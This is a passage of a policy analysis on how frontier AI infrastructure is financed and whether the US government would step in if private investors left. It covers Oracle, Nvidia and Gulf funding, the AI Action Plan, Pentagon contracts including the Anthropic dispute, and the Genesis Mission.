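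EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) explains how Oracle intends to deliver $300 billion of computing with only $20 billion. Suppliers will let Oracle pay later, and customers will bring some of their own hardware and pay in advance. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028. If OpenAI is one of the customers paying in advance, part of Oracle's funding comes indirectly from OpenAI's investors, and Oracle would lose it if they stopped investing.

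*AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes AI finance as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments, in which one missing piece can cause losses for the backers and insurers. Oracle's plan fits that description. Its claim to be fully funded is believable while everyone involved can pay, but is little guide to what would happen in a crash.

Two of the eight buildings at Stargate's Abilene campus were running by autumn 2025, and a year later the campus was nearly complete. Oracle says OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model there. The next large site, in Shackelford County, Texas, had all its permits in November 2026, and Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of new Nvidia chips there within weeks.

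### When an investor walked away

In December 2025 Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm and Oracle's largest data-centre partner, pulled out of the Michigan project. It had backed both the Abilene and New Mexico sites. Blackstone, a bigger private-equity firm, took its place. Construction began in February 2026, and the developer, Related Digital, announced in April that it had secured the financing.

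Most of the money came from the bond market. *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* (Arámburo, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds for the project. The bond manager PIMCO bought about $10 billion of them. Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity, which CommercialSearch notes was less than first expected. The bonds pay 7.5% and mature in 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale. The interest comes to $1.05 billion a year.

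The developer also wanted public help, but got very little. It asked Saline Township for a tax break worth $147 million. In July 2026, after the financing had closed, the township granted about a ninth of that (Gardner, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*).

This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of what happens when private money leaves a frontier AI project. Other private investors replaced it within about four months, even though the project's price had risen from $10 billion to $16 billion, so no government needed to step in.

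But this was an easy test, because one firm left one project during a boom, when Blackstone and PIMCO had plenty of money they wanted to lend or invest. In a crash, they would be trying to reduce their exposure to AI. The Michigan case suggests that a developer would try every other investor, including those who charge more, before turning to a government. It doesn't show what the government would do if they all refused.

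### Nvidia as the guarantor

SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the planned campus in Ohio, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease and can take up to about 8 gigawatts. The project needed a guarantor to go ahead on its present terms, and that guarantor is also a private company. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that the partners expect the first 800 megawatts by 2028.

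Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion of the value of the buildings in the first phase. Dina (2026) describes the terms in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. If OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia pays only any remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has agreed to repay it. In exchange, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first phase and gets a stake in SB Energy.

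When reporters first learned of the deal in July 2026, Nvidia's exposure was $250 billion. By August, Nvidia had cut that by more than half and was no longer promising to cover OpenAI's rent. In November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The guarantee can therefore reassure lenders who are already interested but cannot replace those who have left.

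At its current profits of about $65 billion a quarter, Nvidia could pay the full $105 billion within six months. But those profits come from selling chips for data centres. In a crash, OpenAI would be more likely to default, the buildings would be hard to let or sell, and Nvidia would have much less income to pay with. A government's income does not depend on AI in the same way, so its guarantee would be more credible in a crash. This helps to explain why OpenAI later asked for federal guarantees.

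### Abu Dhabi's money

MGX is the only original Stargate funder backed by a government, which means a foreign government already pays for some American AI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and its backers include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds (state-owned funds that invest a country's savings).

By mid-2026 MGX had invested in three of the leading American developers. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February and a $122 billion round for OpenAI in March. It also took part in a $65 billion round for Anthropic and a $20 billion round for xAI. These totals cover all investors, and MGX's own share was smaller. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's gain from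 Anthropic's share offering at about $20 billion.

In July MGX closed a $49 billion fund for AI. Abu Dhabi is contributing less than that, because MGX raised much of the money elsewhere. 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the investors include sovereign funds from the region, pension funds and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale. MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, about 1.4% of what the four biggest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026.

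Other Gulf states have invested too. 华尔街见闻, the Chinese financial news site that published 卜's article, reported in June that state funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait were putting billions of dollars into the share offering of SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.

### Power plants paid for by Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea, by contrast, are involved because they promised to invest in the United States as part of trade deals. Some of that money is meant for power plants that would serve data centres.

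Japan promised $550 billion in return for lower tariffs. In February 2026 Trump announced the first projects, including a $33 billion gas-fired power plant in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy would run. *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that its 9.2 gigawatts of capacity would make it the largest in American history. Analysts interviewed for *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) saw more pitfalls than promise in the plan. On 5 December, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that the government funding agreement for SB Energy's power plants at the site was still unsigned, almost ten months after the announcement.

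South Korea's project is at an even earlier stage. In September, the South Korean and U.S. governments announced a $22.3 billion gas plant for data centres in Encinal, Texas. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the plant to a $350 billion trade deal. Lee's *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* (2026) reports that the plant should start operating in 2029 and reach full capacity in 2032. The contract to sell its power won't be final until 2027. If AI investment collapsed before then, the plant could lose its intended customers.

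### Would foreign states stay in a crash?

Gulf funds would plausibly keep their AI investments longer than a venture fund would. They invest their states' own oil money over decades, and no outside investors can demand it back. Abu Dhabi also wants American chips and good relations with Washington, so it might buy AI shares when others are selling.

The new MGX fund weakens this argument, because some of its money belongs to the same kinds of institutions that would leave AI in a crash. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reports interest in the fund from North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf. Gulf states also have other uses for their cash. In May 2026, during a boom, 华尔街见闻 reported that an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund was selling billions of dollars of American shares, under a headline joking that even the rich backer was short of money.

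Gulf funds have tried to support a struggling American industry before. In November 2007, as the global financial crisis was beginning, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $7.5 billion into Citigroup. A year later the US government had to rescue the bank anyway. State investors in AI might behave similarly, buying early because prices look low and stopping once they have lost money. That would delay the financing gap by some months and leave less of it for others to fill.

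The security argument could also count against foreign money. A struggling developer would probably have to give a rescuer a large stake and some say over the company. The US government, which in June restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, might not want a foreign state to have that much influence over a frontier developer.

Japan's pledge might be more useful in a crash, because Japan made it to secure lower tariffs and so has a reason to keep paying even if AI looks like a bad investment. The pledge is $550 billion, more than the whole of Stargate, and the US government could ask Japan to spend more of it on data centres without an appropriation from Congress. But the Ohio plant shows that this route can be too slow for a developer that has just lost its investors.

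## The AI Action Plan and defence contracts for AI companies

In July 2025, six months after Trump announced Stargate, the White House published its AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its three signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wrote that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and must win it, as it won the space race. On the opening page, Trump called technological dominance "a national security imperative".

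The AI Action Plan describes the government's job as creating "the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish". It doesn't propose that Congress pay for AI, although Congress paid for the Moon landings.

### What the plan asks agencies to do

The plan has three parts, which cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. Each consists mostly of short instructions to federal agencies. The table sorts the main instructions by what they would do for a frontier developer that had lost its investors.

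| Kind of measure | What agencies would do | What the developer would get |
|---|---|---|
| Removing rules | Repeal regulations that slow AI, spare many data-centre projects a full environmental review, and open federal land to them | Lower costs and faster permits, but no cash |
| Redirecting existing money | Steer research grants, chip-factory subsidies, job-training funds and export finance towards AI | Little, apart from help with foreign sales |
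| Priority access to computing | Sign agreements that put the Department of Defense first in line for cloud companies' computers in a national emergency | Perhaps a paying customer in a war, but nothing in a market crash |
| Starting projects that may need new money | Build automated laboratories and places to test AI systems, and fund research on making models reliable | Some research contracts |

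The AI Action Plan doesn't give a dollar figure for any of these measures. Until Congress appropriates more, agencies have to pay for new projects from their existing budgets. The plan could still have included a request to Congress for a specific sum, like the one the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made in 2021.

The AI Action Plan discusses a shortage of money in one passage. Startups and universities often can't afford the long contracts that hyperscalers require for large amounts of computing. The plan's main remedy is a better market, in which people could buy computing for immediate use or agree today on a price for next year, as they can with oil or wheat. The plan would also continue a small programme that gives researchers access to computing, but keep it "lean".

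The emergency agreements would let the military use existing computers, but only during a major conflict. This looks more like the state taking charge, though someone else would still have to build the computers and keep them running until a conflict began.

### What the race language commits the government to

People who expect the government to replace private money can find support in the AI Action Plan. A government that calls dominance an imperative would be embarrassed if the leading American developers went bankrupt. The AI Action Plan also states that whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards, and by that measure a crash that halved the American industry would look like losing. If the administration is truly committed to this language, it would respond to investors leaving by quickly asking Congress for money and starting to lend to developers or buy much more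 from them.

The same words can also be used to argue for deregulation. In 2025 companies were eager to spend, and their obstacles were permits, electricity and the prospect of new laws. A government could help them win the race at almost no cost by removing rules. If the language is only an argument for deregulation, the government would respond to a crash with more deregulation, such as faster permits or looser limits on selling chips abroad.

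The plan's contents fit the deregulatory reading better, and business leaders praised its deregulation at the time. In reactions archived by The American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie of the cloud company Box welcomed the removal of roadblocks, and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, welcomed permitting reform. But nobody in 2025 had a reason to ask for a rescue, so the lack of one in the plan is weaker evidence than it seems of what officials would do in a crash.

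Buchanan and Collins (2025) explain in *The AI Grand Bargain* why the government has been able to leave AI to companies. Both worked on technology in Joe Biden's White House, and they want the United States to stay ahead of China as much as Trump's officials do. They write that nuclear weapons and spaceflight had no immediate commercial use, so the state had to pay for them. AI has paying customers, so capital markets fund it on a scale that would once have required a government. They call this "wonderful for taxpayers". They ask the state for more electricity, easier immigration for scientists and protection against spies, but they think companies should pay for the new power plants. Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic, so he had some reason to ask for public money if he thought they needed it.

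Their case for private funding rests on the state of the market, which can change. If investors left because AI had turned out to be useful to armies and intelligence agencies but unable to earn back its costs, it would resemble nuclear weapons and spaceflight, which the US government did pay for. This is a better argument for replacing private money with government money than anything in the Action Plan, but it works only if officials still believe in the technology after investors have stopped. It would also justify paying only for what the military needs, which may be much less than the industry had planned to build.

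### The case against racing

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against the idea that a country becomes safer by dropping AI rules to win the AI race. Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and examines whether deregulation brings the security its supporters promise, leaving aside whether there is a race.

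One of those promises is a lasting lead, but Abiri replies that AI spreads too fast for that, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Supporters also say that rules slow companies down. Abiri thinks good rules often help, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires, and points out that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.

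The last promise is national security, which Abiri thinks deregulation would damage most. Deregulation would first make propaganda and cyberattacks easier, then help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually lead countries to deploy AGI they couldn't control. Countries would drop their safeguards out of fear of each other and all end up less safe.

Buchanan and Collins supply part of a reply to Abiri, though they weren't answering him. China cannot make advanced AI chips in large quantities. Test scores measure how good a country's best model is, but they don't measure how many copies of it the country can run. If the United States has several times as many chips, it can put several times as many AI agents to work on weapons design or cyber defence, even when the models are equally good. A lead in chips could well last longer than a lead in model quality.

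The best reply uses Abiri's own evidence. If Chinese developers catch up within months, American rules on American models delay a dangerous capability only by those months, unless China adopts similar rules. Abiri can answer that some safeguards work regardless of who built the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to build a virus designed with any country's AI. The Action Plan would require federally funded research institutions to buy only from suppliers that do these checks, so Trump's officials evidently accept some such rules.

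I think Abiri therefore has a good case against dropping safeguards that don't depend on who leads the race, but a weaker case against the race itself.

Abiri's point about short leads also applies to public funding, though the article doesn't discuss it. If Congress spent $100 billion to put an American lab six months ahead and Chinese developers then caught up, partly by copying the new model's answers, Congress would have to spend again to restore the lead. Using public money to keep existing data centres running for government use would probably improve security more, and after a crash it would also cost less.

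### What the Pentagon has bought

Defence contracts are the most direct way for security concerns to bring an AI company income. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and the next month it awarded contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that they last two years. The companies are to build AI agents for military work, according to Fortune (2025).

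Each contract's $200 million is a ceiling. The Pentagon commits to a smaller amount of work at first and holds options to buy more. The companies receive the full $800 million only if the Pentagon uses every option on all four contracts (Breaking Defense, 2025). There appears to be no public total for what the Pentagon has paid so far. Anthropic probably has not received its full $200 million, because the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed eight months into the contract.

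Even if all four contracts paid their maximum, they would total $400 million a year, less than 0.1% of the hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure for 2026. Google's parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so its $100 million a year would add almost nothing to its revenue. For the younger developers, costs are a more useful comparison than revenue, since anyone rescuing them would have to cover those costs. Anthropic's entire $200 million would pay for about one day of the computing it has promised to buy over the next twelve months.

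The military has since widened its use of AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which doesn't give the agreements' value. Under such agreements the government pays to use existing models, and the developers still have to find the money to train new ones.

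### The June 2026 order

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), he gave the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in the best models from several suppliers. Officials had 90 days to plan how the agencies would get enough computing power, including new high-security data centres.

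The data centres are the part of the order most likely to cost a lot, and the order makes them "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they depend on Congress for funding.

Trump also told agencies to use several suppliers, and blamed earlier administrations for letting them depend on single ones. This would make it easier for the government to let a developer fail, because a military with eight suppliers can lose one without losing access to AI. However, a general crash could weaken many of them at once.

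Trump also told the agencies to make sure that no company could, without the government's approval, switch off, weaken or substantially change an AI system that the military relies on. One way to do this is to keep a copy of the model on government computers. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, no longer depends on the developer's policies or finances. This is a good point, although Grogan was too quick to announce the collapse of the big developers' business, as Anthropic's later share offering showed. If a bankrupt developer's best model kept running on military computers, the Pentagon would lose only future models, and it would have time to decide whether to pay for them.

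### How much room the defence budget has

The military's budget is large enough to make a rescue conceivable. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $1.07 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, almost exactly what the president had requested for that bill. Its summary divides the bill into functions such as pay, equipment and research, so it gives no separate total for AI.

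Paying for a year of Anthropic's computing commitments, about $70 billion, would take about 6.5% of the bill. Replacing half of the hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure would take about a third. Congress could therefore use the defence budget to keep one or two independent developers going if it badly wanted to, but it could not fund the whole AI boom this way without deep cuts to the armed forces.

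Other needs currently come before frontier AI. The committee wanted about $92 billion more than the president had requested for areas it considered critical. Its examples included munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding, but not frontier AI. Some of the drones will use AI, but the money for them goes mainly to drone makers.

Congress has also resisted a much larger request made on security grounds. The administration wanted $1.5 trillion for defence, nearly 50% more than the year before, partly to replace weapons used in the war with Iran. Rainey (2026), in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*, reports that Republicans had hoped to pass $350 billion of it through reconciliation, a procedure that needs no Democratic votes, but couldn't agree among themselves. By late October defence officials and congressional staff were working on a budget of about $1.1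 trillion, while the government ran on temporary funding that expires on 11 December.

The missing $400 billion is more than half of what the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. Congress balked at it even though the president's party held both chambers and weapons stocks were visibly low. A crash might create more urgency than an ordinary budget, but rescuing AI companies would probably be harder to defend to voters than replacing missiles the military had just fired.

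### The conditions on defence money

AI developers may have to give up some control over how their models are used in return for public money, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national-security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

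Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

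The Pentagon has a reasonable concern. A commander who relies on an AI system in a war needs to know that its maker won't restrict it partway through, and elected governments normally decide how a country fights. Anthropic objected to the punishment as well as the contract. The government could have bought another company's model, but it treated Anthropic, an American developer, as a security threat.

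Two courts have ruled differently on the government's measures against Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the measures were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin let the Pentagon stop buying Claude but blocked it from telling military contractors to end unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

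In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company asked in October for the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

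By then Trump had made the Pentagon's position general policy. His June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its principles, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Action Plan adds the political condition that the government should buy large language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", with officials deciding what counts as bias.

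The government was therefore willing to drop one of the country's leading AI developers over contract terms during what it calls a race. This counts against the idea that the government will protect every important AI company because it sees AI as a race. It is weaker evidence of what the government would do in a crash, because Anthropic was in no danger of failing and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

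Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It gave up a customer worth at most $200 million over two years, and less than nine months later investors bought about $81 billion of its shares. A developer that had lost its investors and needed $10 billion from the government would find it much harder to keep its limits on military use. The government could choose which developers to save, and would have little reason to save one that had just refused its terms.

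## The Genesis Mission: federal AI money for science

Four months after the Action Plan, Trump gave the Department of Energy its own AI project. His executive order of 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Genesis Mission comes closer than Stargate to the government doing AI work itself, because federal laboratories do much of the research and run some of the computers.

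The department grew partly out of the Manhattan Project. It still oversees 17 national laboratories, large research centres whose work runs from particle physics to nuclear weapons.

### What Trump ordered

The department's main task is to build a shared computing platform that would connect the laboratories' supercomputers and rented cloud computing with the government's scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots run experiments. For example, a chemist looking for a better battery material could have an AI agent suggest candidates, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory, whose measurements would then improve the model.

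Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform to work on, and the department chose 26. They include fusion power, cheaper nuclear energy, water forecasts and digitising eight decades of nuclear records, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. In July 2026 the mission expanded to more than 15 agencies and took on problems such as childhood cancer, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Much of its security work is on nuclear weapons, including designing their components faster.

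The mission's best-known aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. This aim appears in the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, a budget request for fiscal 2027, but not in the order. In June, a congressman asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright how the department would measure this. Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at getting $2 trillion of research for $1 trillion, according to Zhang's *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (2026). The second measure would be hard to apply because most research has no market price.

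The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to fund the mission if the Energy Department narrows it. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission has 26. The Manhattan Project also had a large budget, whereas Trump's order provides no money and makes the work depend on appropriations in seven of its clauses.

### Where the money comes from

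The Department of Energy has funded research in several rounds. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects, most of them at national laboratories, according to AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy. In March 2026 it invited applications for another $293 million (Department of Energy, 2026). Small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000, and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026).

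In July the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest would get $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. In October the department added $159 million in large awards and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

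| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget law | $265 million | Appropriated and new: $150 million for civilian science, $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency |
| December 2025 awards | $320 million | Appropriated, but mostly moved from existing research budgets |
| March 2026 call for proposals | $293 million | Appropriated, but mostly moved from existing research budgets |
| First 278 awards, July 2026 | Drawn from the March call | Selected; the department can still cancel them during negotiations |
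| Large awards, October 2026 | $159 million | Awarded; may overlap with the March call |
| Commitments by more than 15 agencies, July 2026 | "More than $5 billion" | Pledged, with no breakdown |
| Fiscal 2026 budget for a new AI and quantum office | $0 | Nothing appropriated |
| Fiscal 2027 request for that office | $1.2 billion | Requested, mostly by moving money from other science; both chambers refused |
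| Fiscal 2027 Senate draft | Up to about $468 million | Proposed across three offices; not yet law |

The rows overlap, so they can't be summed. IFP traces most of the money in the first two rounds to the department's regular budget and to funds that laboratories set aside for their own research. Some came from the 2025 budget law. That law's $265 million is the only amount in the table that is clearly both new and appropriated.

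The $5 billion is hard to interpret because the White House doesn't say what period it covers, and counts datasets and research facilities among the agencies' contributions as well as awards. NASA, for example, is offering 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft, which is not new spending on AI.

In its fiscal 2027 request, the administration proposed to pay for the new office largely by cutting the Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research. The new office would get $1.2 billion, mainly for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, while the Office of Science would lose $1.11 billion. Overall, the department's science offices would have gained only $116 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

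Both chambers rejected the new office's budget. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that the department is operating at 2026 funding levels while Congress works out a compromise. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, had been pressing Congress for months and told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding". According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil also wants a bipartisan law to establish the mission, since a future president could cancel an executive order.

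Gil had made the case on security grounds. At an event in April he warned against letting the United States fall behind China in using AI for science, and spoke of the danger of a "strategic surprise". Congress turned down the new office even though it would have cost about one six-hundredth of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that Congress pays whenever officials mention China and AI. The House bill would give the Office of Science $275 million more than in 2026, including $59 million more for its supercomputing programme. Lawmakers seem to have objected less to AI itself than to taking money from existing research, which supports laboratories and universities in many of their districts. A request for new money after a crash wouldn't take from that research, though it would have to be many times larger.

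### The complaint about a "Genesis tax"

From the start, some scientists had expected to lose money. When the department reorganised in November 2025, one longtime observer told Cho, "We can't abandon the rest of science." At the hearing in June, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, accused the department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research.

Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputers for the government and now works in the AI industry, describes how such a tax could work. By his account, the department took the $293 million from its programme offices' research budgets, relabelled it as Genesis money and made those offices compete to get it back. He also found that some projects in the December round had started before the mission.

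The 2027 request would have moved much more money, cutting biological and environmental research by 54%, to $396 million, and materials and chemistry research by 20%, but the supercomputing programme by only 1%. Trump also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at universities, by 55%. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, told Liu that the Genesis awards were a good idea but couldn't replace the foundation's work.

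Gil denies that there is a conflict. In December 2025 he told the House Science Committee that the department's new offices would be "complementary" to basic research, as AIP reported. He argued that past investment in basic science had succeeded and so created the chance to build new industries. A year later he again rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Wright argues that AI tools help every field, so money for AI also benefits the others.

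That is true for some researchers. A fusion laboratory that wins a Genesis award still does fusion research, and may do it faster. But an ecologist who needs to pay for field measurements gets little from a supercomputer, and a team that loses the competition gets nothing. The administration asked to cut the Office of Science's budget by more than a billion dollars, so the complaint was well founded, even though Congress rejected the cut.

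Moving research money could do little for frontier AI in a crash. The entire Office of Science budget, $8.25 billion, would pay for about six weeks of the computing that Anthropic has committed to buy over the next year.

### What the companies give

On 8 October 2026, 11 AI companies promised the mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, about five times what the Senate draft would provide. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Anthropic and Google also contributed.

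By late November, Wilkinson put the industry's total at $2.5 billion, so the October sum probably includes most of the $800 million in partner commitments that the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists for July.

Microsoft promised $60 million in July, of which $40 million is credit for its cloud and AI services over three years and the rest is engineering and support, as Burt explained in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). A laboratory can use the credit to run a model on Microsoft's machines, but not to pay a researcher, buy electricity for its own supercomputer or rent chips from a cheaper supplier.

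A credit can also cost the company much less than its face value. Suppose a company usually charges $10 for an hour on a chip and spends $1 on the electricity. If the chips would otherwise be idle, $200 million of credits costs the company $20 million. If paying customers are waiting for the chips, the same credits cost it close to $200 million in lost sales.

IFP notes that companies in the mission's consortium benefit in return from the department's data, expertise and facilities. Scientists who learn to use one company's models may later pay for them.

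These gifts would be least reliable in a crash. Nvidia could easily keep its promise at first, since $1 billion is less than two days of its recent profits. A bankrupt developer probably couldn't, because its creditors would want any working chips used to earn money. Industry partners in the March call had to sign legally binding letters of commitment, according to Lockwood, but a company with no money could do little to honor them. Gil calls the mission a "decade-long endeavor", but Microsoft's credits last only three years.

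If the government rescued one of these developers, it would partly be rescuing its own supplier. Officials could fairly argue that national laboratories had come to depend on the company's models, but this is a weak reason for a rescue because the government could buy replacements. The companies value everything they have pledged at $2.5 billion, about the cost of two weeks of Anthropic's planned computing. After a crash, other suppliers with idle chips would probably charge less.

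### Could it become a frontier AI project?

The Genesis Mission awards that the Department of Energy announced in October mostly fund teams that each apply AI to a single science. One team will simulate a fusion machine, another will expand a database of RNA structures, and a third will design microchips that can survive in space. A leading lab such as OpenAI instead trains one general-purpose model and sells it for almost any kind of work. The name of the awards suggests that the department already has a frontier project, but the projects are much narrower than that. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for what the department had mostly called AI in July.

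The mission's computers are also much smaller than a leading lab's. Two of its new machines, Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Equinox at Argonne, will have about 10,000 AI chips each, which Lockwood calls modest. If Congress had approved the full $1.2 billion, the department could have bought about 24 megawatts of computing capacity by spending it all at the price implied by Stargate's totals. The first phase of OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio is 800 megawatts.

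The department owned the three fastest supercomputers in the world in November 2025, according to the House Science Committee, but that ranking is a poor guide to who could train the best AI model. The ranking is based on the very precise arithmetic that physics simulations need, and AI companies rarely enter their own clusters. Gil has complained that the government lacks AI supercomputers. IFP thinks industry now spends so much on computing that the department should consider coordinating the work and taking on early risks instead of trying to lead.

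After a crash, the mission might matter more as an organisation than as a source of money. Trump has already ordered a platform that can support large-scale model training. The laboratories have guarded sites, staff with security clearances and decades of experience with very large computers. If the government decided to buy up cheap chips and pool them, it would probably put the Department of Energy in charge and wouldn't need a new agency. It would still need Congress to pay for the chips and electricity, and it would need engineers who know how to train a frontier model.

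### The case for publicly owned AI

Some people want the government to develop its own AI even if private companies have plenty of money. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a September 2024 paper by law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal, calls for the government to build data centres, train models on them, organise public data for AI and hire its own experts. The paper, published by Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, also calls for regulating private AI companies somewhat like utilities, for example by making cloud providers serve all customers on equal terms.

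Their main argument is that a government that relies on a few powerful companies risks having one of them withhold an essential service over a political disagreement. A government with its own experts could also judge contractors' bids better and use AI for problems, such as food insecurity, that may not be profitable to solve. And if a model might be dangerous, they would prefer that publicly accountable officials encounter it before a company's executives do.

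The Genesis Mission doesn't meet Sitaraman and Pascal's standard. In 2024, they were already unhappy that the department's AI plans relied partly on private cloud services and data centres. The public AI they propose would exist alongside the private industry, so it would supplement private money. But it would keep working if private investors left, as long as Congress kept funding it.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood argues that building public frontier models in parallel with industry is "not tractable" and would be very expensive even for a government. He considers staffing the biggest obstacle. To compete with AI companies, the government would have to pay some engineers more than the president earns, and many would still dislike the slow decision-making. He also considers government supercomputers less reliable than commercial ones and challenges a national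 laboratory to train a trillion-parameter model to completion. He would rather extend the partnerships through which the Department of Energy already gets its supercomputers.

Lockwood overstates the proposal's scope when he describes it as a complete public supply chain starting with silicon, because Sitaraman and Pascal's list of public investments doesn't include chip factories. He also asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical service from the government over policy. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, which is at least close to the case Sitaraman and Pascal had in mind. The dispute also shows a drawback of public ownership, since no company could limit how the military used a model that the government had built itself.

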